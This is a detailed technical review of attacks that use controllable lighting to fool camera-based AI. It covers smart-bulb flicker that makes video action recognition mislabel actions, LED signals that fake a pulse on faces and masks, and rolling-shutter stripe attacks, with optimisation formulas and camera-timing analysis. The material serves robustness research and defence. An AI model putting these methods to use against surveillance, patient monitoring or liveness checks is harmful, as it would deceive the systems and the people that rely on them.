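# Adversarial attacks on camera-based AI through controllable lighting

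## How light, cameras and image models fit together

In a lighting attack, the attacker tries to make an image model give a wrong answer by changing the light that falls on a scene, without altering the camera, its software or the objects in view. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes a simple case. A video camera filmed a person performing everyday actions such as ironing, and a neural network trained on labelled clips named the action. A computer sent a sequence of colour changes to a Wi-Fi colour bulb in the room. While the sequence ran, the neural network labelled the ironing as drawing. The correct label returned shortly after the sequence stopped.

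### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, adds that the altered input stays similar to the original. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems*, set a fuller test, in which the model must be right before the change and wrong after it, and a person must recognise the subject both times. A lamp that blinds the camera by whiting out the whole picture defeats the model, but it doesn't produce an adversarial example by this test because it also hides the object from anyone watching the footage.

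A digital attack changes pixel values after the camera has captured the image. A physical attack changes the scene or the light, so that the camera records an altered image. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two by what the attacker can access, with a physical attacker controlling the surroundings but not the sensor or the data pipeline. A lighting attack is a physical attack whose only tool is a light source the attacker controls. Putting a sticker on a road sign is therefore a physical attack but not a lighting attack. The same is true of using a board to cast a shadow on the sign, because the attacker blocks light instead of emitting it.

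A physical attack needs two steps that a digital attack does not, and both can distort the pattern the attacker computed. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes these steps as producing the pattern in the real world and then recapturing it with a camera under whatever conditions hold at that moment. The paper writes the attacked image as $x + R(M(\delta), c)$, where $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the computed pattern, $M$ the production step, $c$ the conditions and $R$ the recapture. For a sticker, $M$ is printing. For a lighting attack, $M$ is producing the pattern with a lamp, which is limited in colour and speed.

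Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's inner workings and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output, as Pony and colleagues did. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical and justifies white-box studies as tests of the worst case. Black-box attackers often compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. Because these terms refer only to knowledge of the model, an attack may be black-box even if the attacker knows the room and the camera very well.

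In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give a specific wrong answer $k$, while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to the clean image and $f(x+\delta)$ is its answer to the altered one, a targeted attack succeeds when $f(x+\delta) = k$ and an untargeted attack succeeds when $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$.

An attack's success rate is the share of trials in which it has its intended effect, so the rate depends on what the attacker intended. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle with surface colours optimised to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times and a turtle twice. The success rate is therefore 82% for a targeted attack, where only "rifle" counts,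 and 98% for an untargeted one, where any wrong label counts. The rate also depends on which trials are included. Pony and colleagues report a "fooling ratio", the percentage of attacked videos that the network misclassifies, excluding videos it already got wrong without an attack. A percentage of 100 photographs of one turtle is hard to compare with a percentage of several thousand different videos, even when the two numbers are the same.

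### What the camera records

The arithmetic of a lighting attack starts from a short model of image formation in Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*. If both light sources hold steady while the camera collects light, it reduces to

$$B = g \, t \, r \, (a + \ell)$$

where $B$ is the recorded brightness of one pixel, $r$ the reflectance of the surface at that point (the share of incoming light that it sends back), $a$ the ambient light, $\ell$ the attacker's light, $t$ the exposure time and $g$ the gain, which is the amplification that turns collected light into a number. The equation applies to red, green and blue separately. A red cup returns little of the light from a blue lamp.

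Multiplied out, the equation describes the sum of two pictures, one of the scene under ambient light alone and one under the attacker's lamp alone. The attacker can adjust only the second, and $\ell$ cannot fall below zero, so unlike a digital attacker, who can raise or lower pixel values, the attacker cannot use the lamp to remove ambient light. The patterns Pony and colleagues computed included both increases and decreases, so they kept the bulb near the middle of its range as a baseline and dimmed it to produce the decreases. An attacker who controls the lamp that already lights a room can therefore make a wider range of changes than one who brings a new lamp, although neither can reduce the daylight from the window.

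The other consequence is that dark surfaces return little of the attacker's light, because $r$ multiplies that light along with everything else. If a white wall reflects 80% of the light and a black coat reflects 5%, and the attacker adds half as much light as the room already has, then in units of the ambient light the wall rises from 0.80 to 1.20 and the coat from 0.05 to 0.075. Both become 50% brighter, but the change on the coat is one sixteenth of the change on the wall. The digital version of the Pony attack adds the same offset to every pixel of a frame, which no lamp can do exactly in a scene with both dark and light surfaces.

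The lamp's effect depends on how large $\ell$ is relative to $a$, so bright surroundings weaken it. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) simulated a pulsed lamp aimed at a camera and scored how much the image differed from an unattacked one. The strongest lamp in the comparison changed the score by 80% at night and by 3.5% in daytime lighting.

The same work qualifies the rule that light can only add. Many cameras combine several exposures of different lengths into one picture to keep detail in both bright and dark areas, a technique called temporal high dynamic range. The software that merges the exposures relies on the light staying constant. Pulses of light fall unevenly across the exposures, and the merged picture can come out darker than it would with no added light. On a battery-powered security camera, Domeke and colleagues measured a median brightness of 11.2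 in the clean scene, 68.2 under steady added light and 9.0 under their pulses. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures under the pulses. The equation still holds for each separate exposure, which received at least as much light as before, because the darkening happens later, in the processing. $B$ is therefore not yet the image that reaches a model. A pixel also has a maximum value, past which more light changes nothing, and software inside the camera, usually proprietary, changes brightness and colour.

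### Exposure, white balance and shutter

Exposure time is how long each row or pixel collects light for one image. A long exposure records a flickering lamp at close to its mean brightness, while a short one can capture the lamp in a single state.

Automatic exposure adjusts $t$ and $g$ to keep the picture at a usable brightness. When an attacker's lamp brightens part of a scene, the camera may shorten the exposure for the whole scene, which, according to the equation, would darken surfaces the lamp does not reach. Automatic exposure also partly cancels any brightness change that covers the whole scene.

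White balance rescales the red, green and blue values so that white things look white under tinted light. It counteracts a steady coloured lamp, though neither fully nor predictably. *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (Noever, 2026) describes this problem in a system that sends hidden messages from a smart bulb to a camera, without attacking a model. Although Noever set the camera to restrain automatic exposure and white balance, the recorded colour drifted by about 10 units in one run. The two bulb colours he needed to distinguish were only 5.6 units apart, and the receiver read 56% of the bits correctly, little better than guessing. Frequent recalibration against known colours solved the problem, but a lighting attacker cannot count on that remedy because, as Sayles and colleagues observe, nobody at the camera's end is cooperating.

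The shutter determines when each part of the image collects light. A global shutter exposes all rows at the same time, so a change in the lamp affects the whole image equally. A rolling shutter, which most consumer cameras use, starts exposing each row slightly later than the one above. The camera can read out finished rows while later rows are still collecting light, which allows a higher frame rate at a lower price. If the lamp changes fast enough, neighbouring rows record different light and the image shows horizontal stripes.

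### Attacks by speed and by shape

The most useful way to sort lighting attacks is by how fast the light changes, because that determines which properties of the camera and the model matter.

The slowest attacks use light that does not change at all. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), the attacker points a lamp at the middle of a robot's workspace and cannot adjust it afterwards. The robot is controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker only has to search beforehand for the lighting that throws the robot furthest off its intended path. The attack needs no timing, so the type of shutter hardly matters, but automatic exposure and white balance have enough time to respond.

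Other attacks change the light from frame to frame. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) studies agents that follow written directions through indoor spaces, and compares one constant brightness with lights that switch at only a few critical steps of the route. In the Pony experiment, the light changes continually, giving every frame its own uniform tint. The pattern exists only across the sequence of frames, and it works because the main network that Pony and colleagues attacked processes 90 frames together before it classifies the action. A model that labels each frame separately would not detect the pattern.

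The fastest attacks change the light within one frame. Sayles and colleagues flickered a light too fast for the eye to see, and a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row, turned the flicker into coloured stripes. Domeke and colleagues also pulsed light while the camera took a single picture, but their attack relies on how the camera merges exposures rather than on the order in which it records rows. Attacks this fast depend heavily on the camera. For example, a global shutter removes the stripes and a long exposure blurs them.

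Lighting attacks also differ in how much they control the light's shape in space. With a lamp that lights a whole scene, an attacker can set very few values. For a 90-frame clip, the Pony attack sets one value each for red, green and blue in every frame, or 270 in all. A digital attacker who can change every pixel of the same clip, at 224 by 224 pixels, can set about 13.5 million values. Beams that draw a shape fall between the two. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) lists earlier attacks with projectors and laser beams, and itself uses a localised patch of light with a chosen geometry and colour. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) also lists arranged reflections and short-lived patterns projected onto an object.

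That extra freedom requires the projection to be aligned with the camera's view. *CAPAA* (2025), a study of projector attacks, reports that even small camera movements can weaken them considerably, and both it and the later *VIPA* (2026) propose methods meant to hold up when the viewpoint changes. A lamp that fills the room gives the attacker less detailed control, but camera movement matters much less because a matte surface under the lamp looks about equally bright from anywhere.

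### What an ordinary smart bulb allows

Noever tested a Philips WiZ A19 bulb, which accepts commands to turn on or off and to set its colour, brightness, colour temperature (how warm or cool its white is) or one of several preset scenes. Anyone who can send it commands, whether owner or intruder, can control all of these and can set red, green and blue separately.

Such a bulb is slow to change colour because its firmware smooths each change over roughly half a second, and commands that arrive much faster blend together. A camera running at 30 frames a second records about 15 frames in that time, so the bulb can shift gradually between colours but cannot give each frame a different one. The bulb in the Pony experiment also took time to brighten and fade, so the researchers favoured smoother patterns. A bulb controlled only by such commands seems unable to flicker within a single frame, and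 Sayles and colleagues used programmable LEDs for that. Noever measured only one model, and other makes may respond faster.

The bulb is much better at making fine changes in colour. With the camera inside or right beside the lampshade, Noever's receiver recovered 99% of the bits of a short message sent using two colours that were closer together than the conventional threshold at which people can tell colours apart. A camera can therefore register changes in a bulb that a person in the room would probably miss, but this doesn't show that such small changes would mislead a model. Noever's software was looking for two known colours and kept checking them against fresh references, whereas an attack has to change the answer of a model trained on ordinary, variable lighting.

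### Expectation over transformation

A pattern computed for one exact image tends to fail in a real room, since the next image will differ in viewpoint, noise, colour and timing. Athalye and colleagues introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation, which optimises the attack over many random changes of this kind so that it survives them. Written for a lamp, the formula is

$$\max_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\log P(k \mid I(s,c))\big]$$

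Here $s$ is the signal the lamp emits, $c$ a random draw from a range of conditions $C$, $I(s,c)$ the image the camera would record given both, and $P(k \mid I)$ the probability the model gives to the wrong answer $k$. The attacker's computer draws a batch of conditions, calculates which small change to $s$ would raise the average, makes that change and repeats with a new batch. Athalye and colleagues also subtract a penalty for visible difference from the original. Sayles and colleagues omit the penalty because the eye cannot follow their flicker, and they average over viewpoint, lighting, colour errors and the unknown offset between lamp and camera. Pony and colleagues average over the frame at which the pattern starts.

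The range $C$ is a guess, because nobody can list every condition that a real room will produce. A wider range covers more of those conditions, but an attack that must work under more conditions generally needs a stronger change. When Athalye and colleagues moved from flat images to the surfaces of simulated three-dimensional objects, the average colour change per pixel rose about a hundredfold, while the average share of views with the intended wrong label fell from 96% to 83%. For a lamp, a stronger change means brighter light, deeper colour or more obvious flicker. When Pony and colleagues tested their attack in a room, the pattern they had optimised to work on any action and from any starting frame was strong enough for a human observer to see.

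## A smart bulb that flickers from frame to frame

The colour changes that made the network mistake ironing for drawing began as an attack on video files. Pony and colleagues first searched for changes that misled the network when a computer added them to recorded clips, then played such changes through a lamp. Nearly all of their measurements come from the clips, and their evidence for the lamp is a set of filmed demonstrations. How much the experiment shows about real lighting therefore depends on how well the results carry over from the clips to a real room.

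The network, I3D (for "inflated 3D"), slides small learned filters over its input. Its designers stretched the filters of ordinary image networks, which cover a patch of one picture, through time. Each filter covers a patch in several successive frames, so it can respond to change as well as shape. I3D learned to name actions from Kinetics-400, a public collection of about 275,000 clips sorted into 400 actions.

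### One colour offset per frame

Because the digital attack tints each frame evenly, with one offset per colour, a clip of $T$ frames takes $3T$ numbers, or 270 for I3D's 90 frames. If $\delta$ stands for the whole set of offsets, the computer looks for the $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(X_n+\delta),\,t_n\big) + \lambda\big(\beta_1 D_1(\delta) + \beta_2 D_2(\delta)\big)$$

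where $X_n$ is one of $N$ training clips, $t_n$ its correct label and $F$ the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the attack still is from success, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are penalties for visibility, and $\lambda$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the balance between them. To attack a single clip, the attacker sets $N$ to 1.

The loss starts from the gap between the correct label and its strongest rival:

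$$\ell_m = y_t - \max_{i \neq t} y_i + m, \qquad \ell = \max\!\Big(0,\ \min\big(\ell_m^2/m,\ \ell_m\big)\Big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the probability of the correct label and $m$ is a small margin. Once a wrong label leads by $m$, the loss is zero, and the search gains nothing by making the network more confident in its mistake. After that, only the penalties affect the search, and they shrink the pattern. The squared term makes the loss level off gradually, because an abrupt switch between success and failure kept the search from converging. In one run that Pony and colleagues plot, the pattern grew until a wrong label took the lead after about 40 steps, then began to shrink soon afterwards.

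The penalty $D_1$, for "thickness", grows with the size of the offsets:

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{i}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$$

The penalty $D_2$, for "roughness", grows with the jumps from frame to frame and with sudden changes of trend:

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{i}\Big(\lVert\delta_{i+1}-\delta_i\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta_{i+1}-2\delta_i+\delta_{i-1}\rVert^2\Big)$$

In the reported results, thickness and roughness are simpler averages. Thickness is the mean size of an offset, and roughness is the mean change between neighbouring frames, both as percentages of the pixel range. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a thickness of 1% is an average shift of about 2.5 levels.

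It is hard to make a pattern both thin and smooth. On a hard-to-attack clip of a juggler, penalising only thickness gave a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%, while penalising only roughness gave a thickness of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%. Pony and colleagues found the thicker, smoother pattern less noticeable, which makes sense if people notice flicker more readily than a slow drift of colour. But they report no trial with viewers, so the link between these two measures and what people notice rests on their own judgement.

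### A pattern with no fixed start

Unlike an attacker who alters a video file, an attacker with a lamp does not know which frame the network will treat as the first. In the room experiment, the camera delivered 25 frames a second, and about twice a second the network gave an answer based on the latest 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds of video. Each window therefore began 12 or 13 frames after the previous one, and the lamp received no signal when a new window began.

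Pony and colleagues solved this by playing the pattern in a loop as long as the window. Any 90 successive frames then contain all 90 colours once each, in the right order but cut at an arbitrary point. A window that opens on the 31st colour runs through to the 90th and goes on with colours 1 to 30. Such a rotation is a cyclic shift, and only 90 of them exist. During training, the computer rotates the pattern by a random number of frames $\tau$ before adding it to each clip, so that the search minimises

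$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\ell\big(F(X+\mathrm{Roll}(\delta,\tau)),\,t\big)\Big]$$

together with the same penalties. $\mathrm{Roll}$ is the rotation. This is expectation over transformation with the starting frame as the only thing that varies, and the result is a pattern that works on average from any start.

Randomly rotating the pattern by whole frames accounts only for where the loop starts. It doesn't cover a bulb that changes colour halfway through an exposure, which blends two neighbouring colours in one frame, or a bulb that runs slightly fast or slow relative to the camera, which squeezes or stretches the whole loop. A smooth pattern should be less affected by both problems because its neighbouring colours are nearly the same.

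### Results on recorded clips

Pony and colleagues fooled I3D on all of several hundred clips by making a separate pattern for each, with an average thickness of only 1.0%. Patterns made for a whole class of action, such as all ironing clips, fooled it on 90.2% of new clips from that class, averaged over 100 classes, but needed a thickness of 13.0%. A universal pattern, which has to work on any action so that the attacker doesn't need to know the clip, fooled it on 93.0% of 5,000 test clips. Its thickness was 15.5%, more than fifteen times that of the single-clip patterns. When the universal pattern also had to work from any starting frame, the success rate fell to 83.1% and the thickness rose to 18.0%, an average shift of about 46 levels out of 255.

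Colour swings of that size would disturb a recogniser even if they were random. Pony and colleagues checked this with three kinds of random flicker, each derived from the universal pattern: values drawn uniformly between its lowest and highest offsets, random jumps between those two extremes, and the pattern's own values shuffled across frames and colours. The table gives the percentage of clips on which each one fooled I3D. The first column gives the largest allowed offset as a share of the pixel range.

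| Largest offset | Random values | Random extremes | Shuffled pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 26.2 |
| 10% | 14.2 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 58.4 |
| 15% | 20.3 | 34.2 | 29.3 | 78.1 |
| 20% | 32.1 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 93.0 |

The shuffled pattern is the fairest comparison because it has the same average strength as the optimised one, whereas the random values are weaker on average and the random extremes use full strength in every frame. By that comparison, 42 of the 93 percentage points at 20% come from disturbance alone, and the remaining 51 come from the arrangement of the numbers. Measured against random extremes, disturbance alone accounts for slightly more than half. The 93% figure is correct, but attributing all of it to the arrangement would overstate the arrangement's effect by a factor of about two.

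The pattern's design matters less for three other networks, which read clips of 16 frames. On one of them, R3D, the optimised pattern reached 90.3% and the shuffled one 57.6%, nearly two thirds as much. Comparison with random flicker also weakens the evidence for black-box attacks. At the 20% limit, a pattern computed on one of these networks fooled another on 56% to 75% of clips, but this was only 12 to 17 percentage points more than the strongest random flicker achieved on that second network. An attacker without access to the model would get most of the effect by flickering the lamp at random.

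There is no random-flicker baseline for the time-independent pattern, which works from any starting frame and is the only universal pattern that a lamp can use. Random flicker doesn't depend on when it starts, so it should be just as effective when the timing is unknown. If the largest offsets in the time-independent pattern are also near 20%, its lead over random flicker is about 35 to 41 points.

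In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the digital flicker on four networks, using 1,900 clips that all four had classified correctly. The flicker cut accuracy from 100% to between 29% and 37%. Their version of I3D read 32 frames instead of 90, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones, but they confirm that other researchers can reproduce the attack and that it works on other architectures. Shuffling the attacked clips' frames before classification raised accuracy to between 71% and 83%.

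That recovery suggests, as the shuffled baseline did, that much of the damage depends on order. Recognition itself depends surprisingly little on order. When Hwang and colleagues replaced each clip with a single repeated frame, the four networks still named the action correctly 62% to 69% of the time, apparently from objects and backgrounds. The flicker therefore exploits a sensitivity to change over time that these networks hardly need for their task.

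### From the file to the lamp

To run the attack in a room, Pony and colleagues kept the bulb at about half brightness when idle and smoothed the pattern to suit its slow response. They also calibrated the bulb's colours against the camera's, because the sensor registers red, green and blue at different strengths than the bulb emits them, and light from one colour of the bulb leaks into the sensor's other channels.

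The smoothing probably matters more than its brief mention in the paper suggests. The universal pattern with fixed timing has a roughness of 15.7% and a thickness of 15.5%. A sequence that jumps at random between equally large positive and negative offsets would have about the same ratio, so this pattern is nearly as jumpy as noise, and a slow bulb would smear it. The time-independent pattern is smoother, with a roughness of 14.0% and a thickness of 18.0%. Pony and colleagues do not report how many clips the still smoother patterns for the lamp would fool.

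The bulb also has to supply a good part of the room's light. If the camera records a surface at half of its pixel range, the bulb at its resting level must provide at least two fifths of the light on that surface to shift the recorded value by a fifth of the range in either direction. This estimate ignores the camera's own processing. A dark coat recorded at a tenth of the range cannot darken by that much.

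Pony and colleagues demonstrated two versions of the attack. In the scene-based version, they filmed a room without any attack, computed a time-independent pattern for that recording, and played it in a similar scene where the person stood differently and wore other clothes. Their plot of the ironing example, which used this version, shows that both the switch to the wrong label and the return to the right one lag behind the lamp, because the 90-frame window takes time to fill. The universal version assumes no knowledge of the scene or the action.

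The main text and appendix document the lamp attack with videos, a probability plot, photographs and a list of equipment, but they do not report a success rate or a run in which the same bulb flickered at random. The missing random run is a serious gap for the universal version, because random flicker of similar strength fools I3D on nearly half of the clips when applied to video files. It matters less for the scene-based version, because Pony and colleagues describe that perturbation as small, and small random flicker has little effect on video files (a fooling rate of about 12% at the 5% limit). The demonstrations do show that an ordinary smart bulb can push a video network into a stable wrong answer while the person in view continues the same action.

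Later summaries have confused results from altered video files with results from a real bulb in a room. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), which identified no other physical attack on action recognition, credits a flickering LED bulb with a 93% fooling ratio across several networks, but that figure comes from altered files and only one network, I3D. The survey also describes the offset as practically unnoticeable, whereas Pony and colleagues acknowledge that their universal pattern is visible in the room. They suggest using it where nobody watches the footage, or where a viewer would attribute the flicker to a faulty lamp.

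*NetFlick*, a poster from the University of California, San Diego, and KDDI Research, uses the idea to attack a different part of the pipeline, learned video compression, in which a neural network compresses the video. It describes flicker patterns for a smart bulb that degrade both the compression and the classifier that receives the compressed video.

### A false heartbeat

Researchers have measured a lamp's success rates against a related task, estimating a person's pulse from video. Blood absorbs part of the light that falls on skin, so each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the face, and software can detect this. Hospitals could use the method to monitor patients without contact, and face-recognition systems could use it to tell a living face from a mask. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) imitated the colour change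 with an LED.

Like Pony and colleagues, they first altered video files. They attacked RPNet, a neural network that estimates pulse from face video, by changing each colour value by at most 1 level out of 255. When they could change each pixel separately, they made RPNet output a heart rate they had chosen 99.9% of the time. They then restricted the attack to match a simple lamp: it had to make the same change across the whole frame, could only add light, and could not use the person's real pulse. The attack still worked 92.9% of the time.

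The physical version needs no training against random starts, because a heart rate is a frequency and a steady oscillation has the same frequency whenever the camera starts recording. The colours used in the digital attack lay roughly along a line, so the researchers made the LED's colour move back and forth along that line at the target rate. They placed the LED just below the chin, out of frame, and filmed four people for two minutes at each of four target rates between 40 and 300 beats per minute. They also filmed a 3D-printed mask. The table compares RPNet with CHROM and POS, two older methods that compute the pulse from fixed colour formulas.

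| Method | Mean error without attack (beats per minute) | Mean error under attack | Success on live faces | Success on the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 0.06 | 26.9 | 29.8% | 100.0% |
| CHROM | 0.16 | 2.7 | 5.9% | 75.0% |
| POS | 0.07 | 102.8 | 93.0% | 99.2% |

The errors are for live faces. For these faces, success is the share of time the estimate was closer to the attacker's rate than to the true pulse. The mask has no pulse, so success there is the share of time the estimate was within 2 beats of the attacker's rate. The last two columns therefore measure success differently.

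The attack's success rate against RPNet fell from 92.9% with altered video files to 29.8% with a real lamp. Part of that drop comes from the choice of target heart rates. Speth and colleagues included 300 beats per minute, beyond the normal human range, to find the limits of the attack, and RPNet resisted both that rate and 40. If those two contributed almost nothing, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time at the middle rates of 120 and 200. The rest probably has to do with distance. In a separate test, they moved the LED closer every 30 seconds, and the estimate stayed correct until one of these moves, then jumped to the false rate. The LED was weak compared with the room light, so the attack either determined the estimate or hardly affected it.

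CHROM resisted the attack mainly because, early in its calculation, it filters out frequencies outside the plausible range of a heartbeat. Without the filter, its average error rose from 2.7 to 86.3 beats per minute. With the filter moved to the end of the calculation, the error was 36.3.

The mask is the more worrying case because an impostor can choose where to put the LED, while an attacker would struggle to hide one under a patient's chin. The mask also had no real pulse to interfere with the false one. However, Speth and colleagues tested only the pulse estimators, not a complete system for detecting masks. Such a system might detect the attack because the false pulse on the mask was fainter than the pulse on live faces.

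### Newer video models

Nobody appears to have published a test of frame-by-frame lamp flicker on the video models of 2025 and 2026. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 video classifiers and 14 attacks in one benchmark, but all 14 attacks alter the video file, and the flickering attack is not among them. The newer classifiers are still vulnerable to attack. Across 19 models tested on 100 Kinetics-400 clips, the attacks succeeded on average on 49.5% to 76.9% of the clips a model had first classified correctly. The differences seemed to depend more on how a model combines evidence over time than on its broad type. Flicker acts only over time, so its effect could vary a good deal between models.

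The closest recent physical test on video models uses a printed texture. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) optimised a texture to stick on an object in view and tried it on current models such as V-JEPA2 and InternVideo2. It calls the physical robustness of such models "largely underexplored". In action-recognition clips with the texture inserted by computer, the optimised texture overturned 26.0% of correct answers on average and a random texture 2.3%. Random flicker on I3D came much closer to matching optimised flicker, presumably because a lamp changes the whole picture and a texture only a small part of it. Any new lamp experiment would therefore need a random control even more than the texture experiment did. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* does use real light, but it targets a robot with a steady spotlight.

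We can only guess whether the I3D result carries over to video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in words. These models usually do not read every frame. *VidDoS* (2026), which attacks them with altered files to make them produce endless output, notes that sampling frames and pooling information over time dilutes faint noise spread across the picture. Flicker would avoid some of this dilution because averaging across an evenly tinted frame preserves the tint. But averaging over time would still cancel opposite changes in tint, and a model that reads only every tenth frame would miss most of a pattern computed for 90 consecutive frames. The attacker would have to recompute the pattern for the frames the model samples, without knowing which frames those will be.

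## LED light that flickers faster than the eye can see

The flicker in the Pony experiment works on a network that processes many frames together. To make a classifier err on a single photograph, the light has to change while the camera is recording it. Sayles and colleagues did this with a pair of programmable LEDs and a phone. In their leading example, a classifier recognised a coffee mug with 55% confidence under steady light, but labelled it "perfume" with 70% confidence when the LEDs flickered. The phone's picture showed coloured stripes across the mug, while a person in the room was meant to see only a mug under a lamp.

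### From flicker to stripes

The stripes come from the timing of the rolling shutter. If the first row starts to collect light at time $t_0$ and each row starts $t_r$ later than the one above, row $y$ starts at

$$t_y = t_0 + (y-1)\,t_r$$

and stops at $t_y + t_e$, where $t_e$ is the exposure time. The room supplies steady ambient light of intensity $\alpha$. The attacker's lamp has a full intensity $\beta$ and runs at each moment at a fraction $f(t)$ of it, between 0 and 1. A pixel in column $x$ of row $y$ adds up the light that arrives during its row's exposure:

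$$I(x,y) = \rho\, r(x,y) \int_{0}^{t_e} \big(\alpha + \beta f(t_y+u)\big)\,du$$

Here $r$ is the reflectance of the surface, $\rho$ the camera's gain and $u$ the time since the row began to collect light. The ambient light is constant, so its share of the integral is simply $\alpha t_e$. The lamp's share depends only on the average of the signal over that row's exposure, which Sayles and colleagues call $g(y)$:

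$$g(y) = \frac{1}{t_e}\int_{0}^{t_e} f(t_y+u)\,du$$

Substituting it gives the stripe equation:

$$I(x,y) = \rho\, r\, t_e\, \alpha + \rho\, r\, t_e\, \beta\, g(y) = I_{\mathrm{amb}}(x,y) + I_{\mathrm{sig}}(x,y)\; g(y)$$

$I_{\mathrm{amb}}$ is the picture under room light alone, and $I_{\mathrm{sig}}$ is the picture under the lamp alone at full power. As with a steady lamp, the photograph is the sum of the two pictures, but each row of the second picture now has its own brightness. Red, green and blue each have their own $g(y)$, so the rows can also differ in colour.

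Because $g(y)$ does not depend on $x$, the attacker cannot control how the pattern varies from left to right. If both lights fall evenly on the scene, the flicker brightens every pixel in a row by the same factor within each colour channel. The attacker can therefore put horizontal bands across the mug, but not a vertical edge or a circle.

### Why the exposure time matters so much

The Samsung Galaxy S7's camera captures an image in 3,024 rows, which it reads about 10 microseconds apart. The classifier works on a much smaller image, so Sayles and colleagues treated every 12 rows as one. That leaves 252 effective rows of 120 microseconds each, which the camera reads in about 30 milliseconds.

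An exposure of 1/2000 of a second lasts 500 microseconds, or about 4.2 effective rows. Rows closer together than that collect some of the same light, so their averages cannot vary independently. The picture can therefore hold about 60 independent bands (252 divided by 4.2). The table does the same calculation for longer exposures. Its last column shows how much contrast remains in a stripe pattern that repeats every 20 rows. If the exposure spans $n$ rows and the pattern repeats every $p$ rows, averaging multiplies the contrast by $|\sin(\pi n/p)|/(\pi n/p)$.

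| Exposure time | Effective rows it spans | Independent bands | Contrast left in stripes repeating every 20 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 s | 4 | 60 | 93% |
| 1/750 s | 11 | 23 | 56% |
| 1/250 s | 33 | 8 | 17% |
| 1/120 s | 69 | 4 | 9% |

At exposures of 1/750 s and shorter, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label about 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%. Success fell as longer exposures removed more detail, and the attack stopped working beyond 1/250 s. The lamp still affects the picture at 1/250 s, where a pattern that repeats only twice from top to bottom would keep almost 90% of its contrast. But at that exposure the attacker has only eight bands in three colours, which give about two dozen numbers to adjust, compared with about 180 at 1/2000 s. That is apparently too few to steer the classifier to a chosen label.

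The number of bands is the time the camera takes to sweep the picture divided by the exposure time, so it varies between cameras. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) worked out the row timing of a surveillance camera that sweeps its visible rows in about 20 milliseconds. At an exposure time of 1/750 s, it has room for 15 bands, compared with 23 for the phone. The surveillance camera would also record only about two thirds of a signal made for the phone in each picture. In a comparison of optical attacks, Domeke and colleagues list rolling-shutter attacks among those that require the attacker to profile the specific camera.

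The same mechanism affects many rolling-shutter cameras. Köhler and colleagues aimed a flickering laser into the lenses of seven and produced stripes in all of them, while a global-shutter camera showed none. They also used the same row timing to predict the width of the stripes, and their predictions closely matched recordings from two of the cameras.

But in their simulations, a longer exposure made the attack stronger, which seems to contradict the result with the mug. They compared exposures of 32 and 200 microseconds, both shorter than any for which Sayles and colleagues report a success rate. They also had a cruder aim, to stop an object detector from finding things. A bright band does that wherever it falls, and a longer exposure makes it wider and brighter. To get a mug classified as perfume, the bands must have particular colours in a particular order, which is lost when a longer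 exposure blurs them.

### Exposure times in ordinary rooms

Sayles and colleagues chose the exposure times for their tests. They do not report what the phone would have set automatically in the same light, and the attack's relevance to a home depends heavily on that.

The best available exposure figures are from outdoors. The surveillance camera that Köhler and colleagues tested automatically set its exposure to 32 microseconds in sunshine and 200 under cloud. At a fixed gain, the exposure a camera needs is inversely proportional to the light level. This camera would therefore reach 1/750 s in light about seven times dimmer than on that cloudy day, and 1/250 s in light 20 times dimmer. A lit room is typically 20 to 100 times dimmer than an overcast day, which would put the exposure between 1/250 and 1/50 s, where the attack no longer works. This estimate is rough because a camera can raise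 its gain instead of lengthening the exposure.

Mains lighting is another reason to use long exposures indoors. Many lamps flicker at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, which puts faint bands across pictures taken at short exposures, even without an attack. A camera can avoid the bands by exposing each row for a whole number of flicker cycles, because $g(y)$ is then the same for every row. The shortest such exposure is 1/100 or 1/120 s, at least twice the longest at which the attack worked. Sayles and colleagues acknowledge that mains flicker would disturb their stripes at short exposures and suggest adding it to the simulation, but they did not test this.

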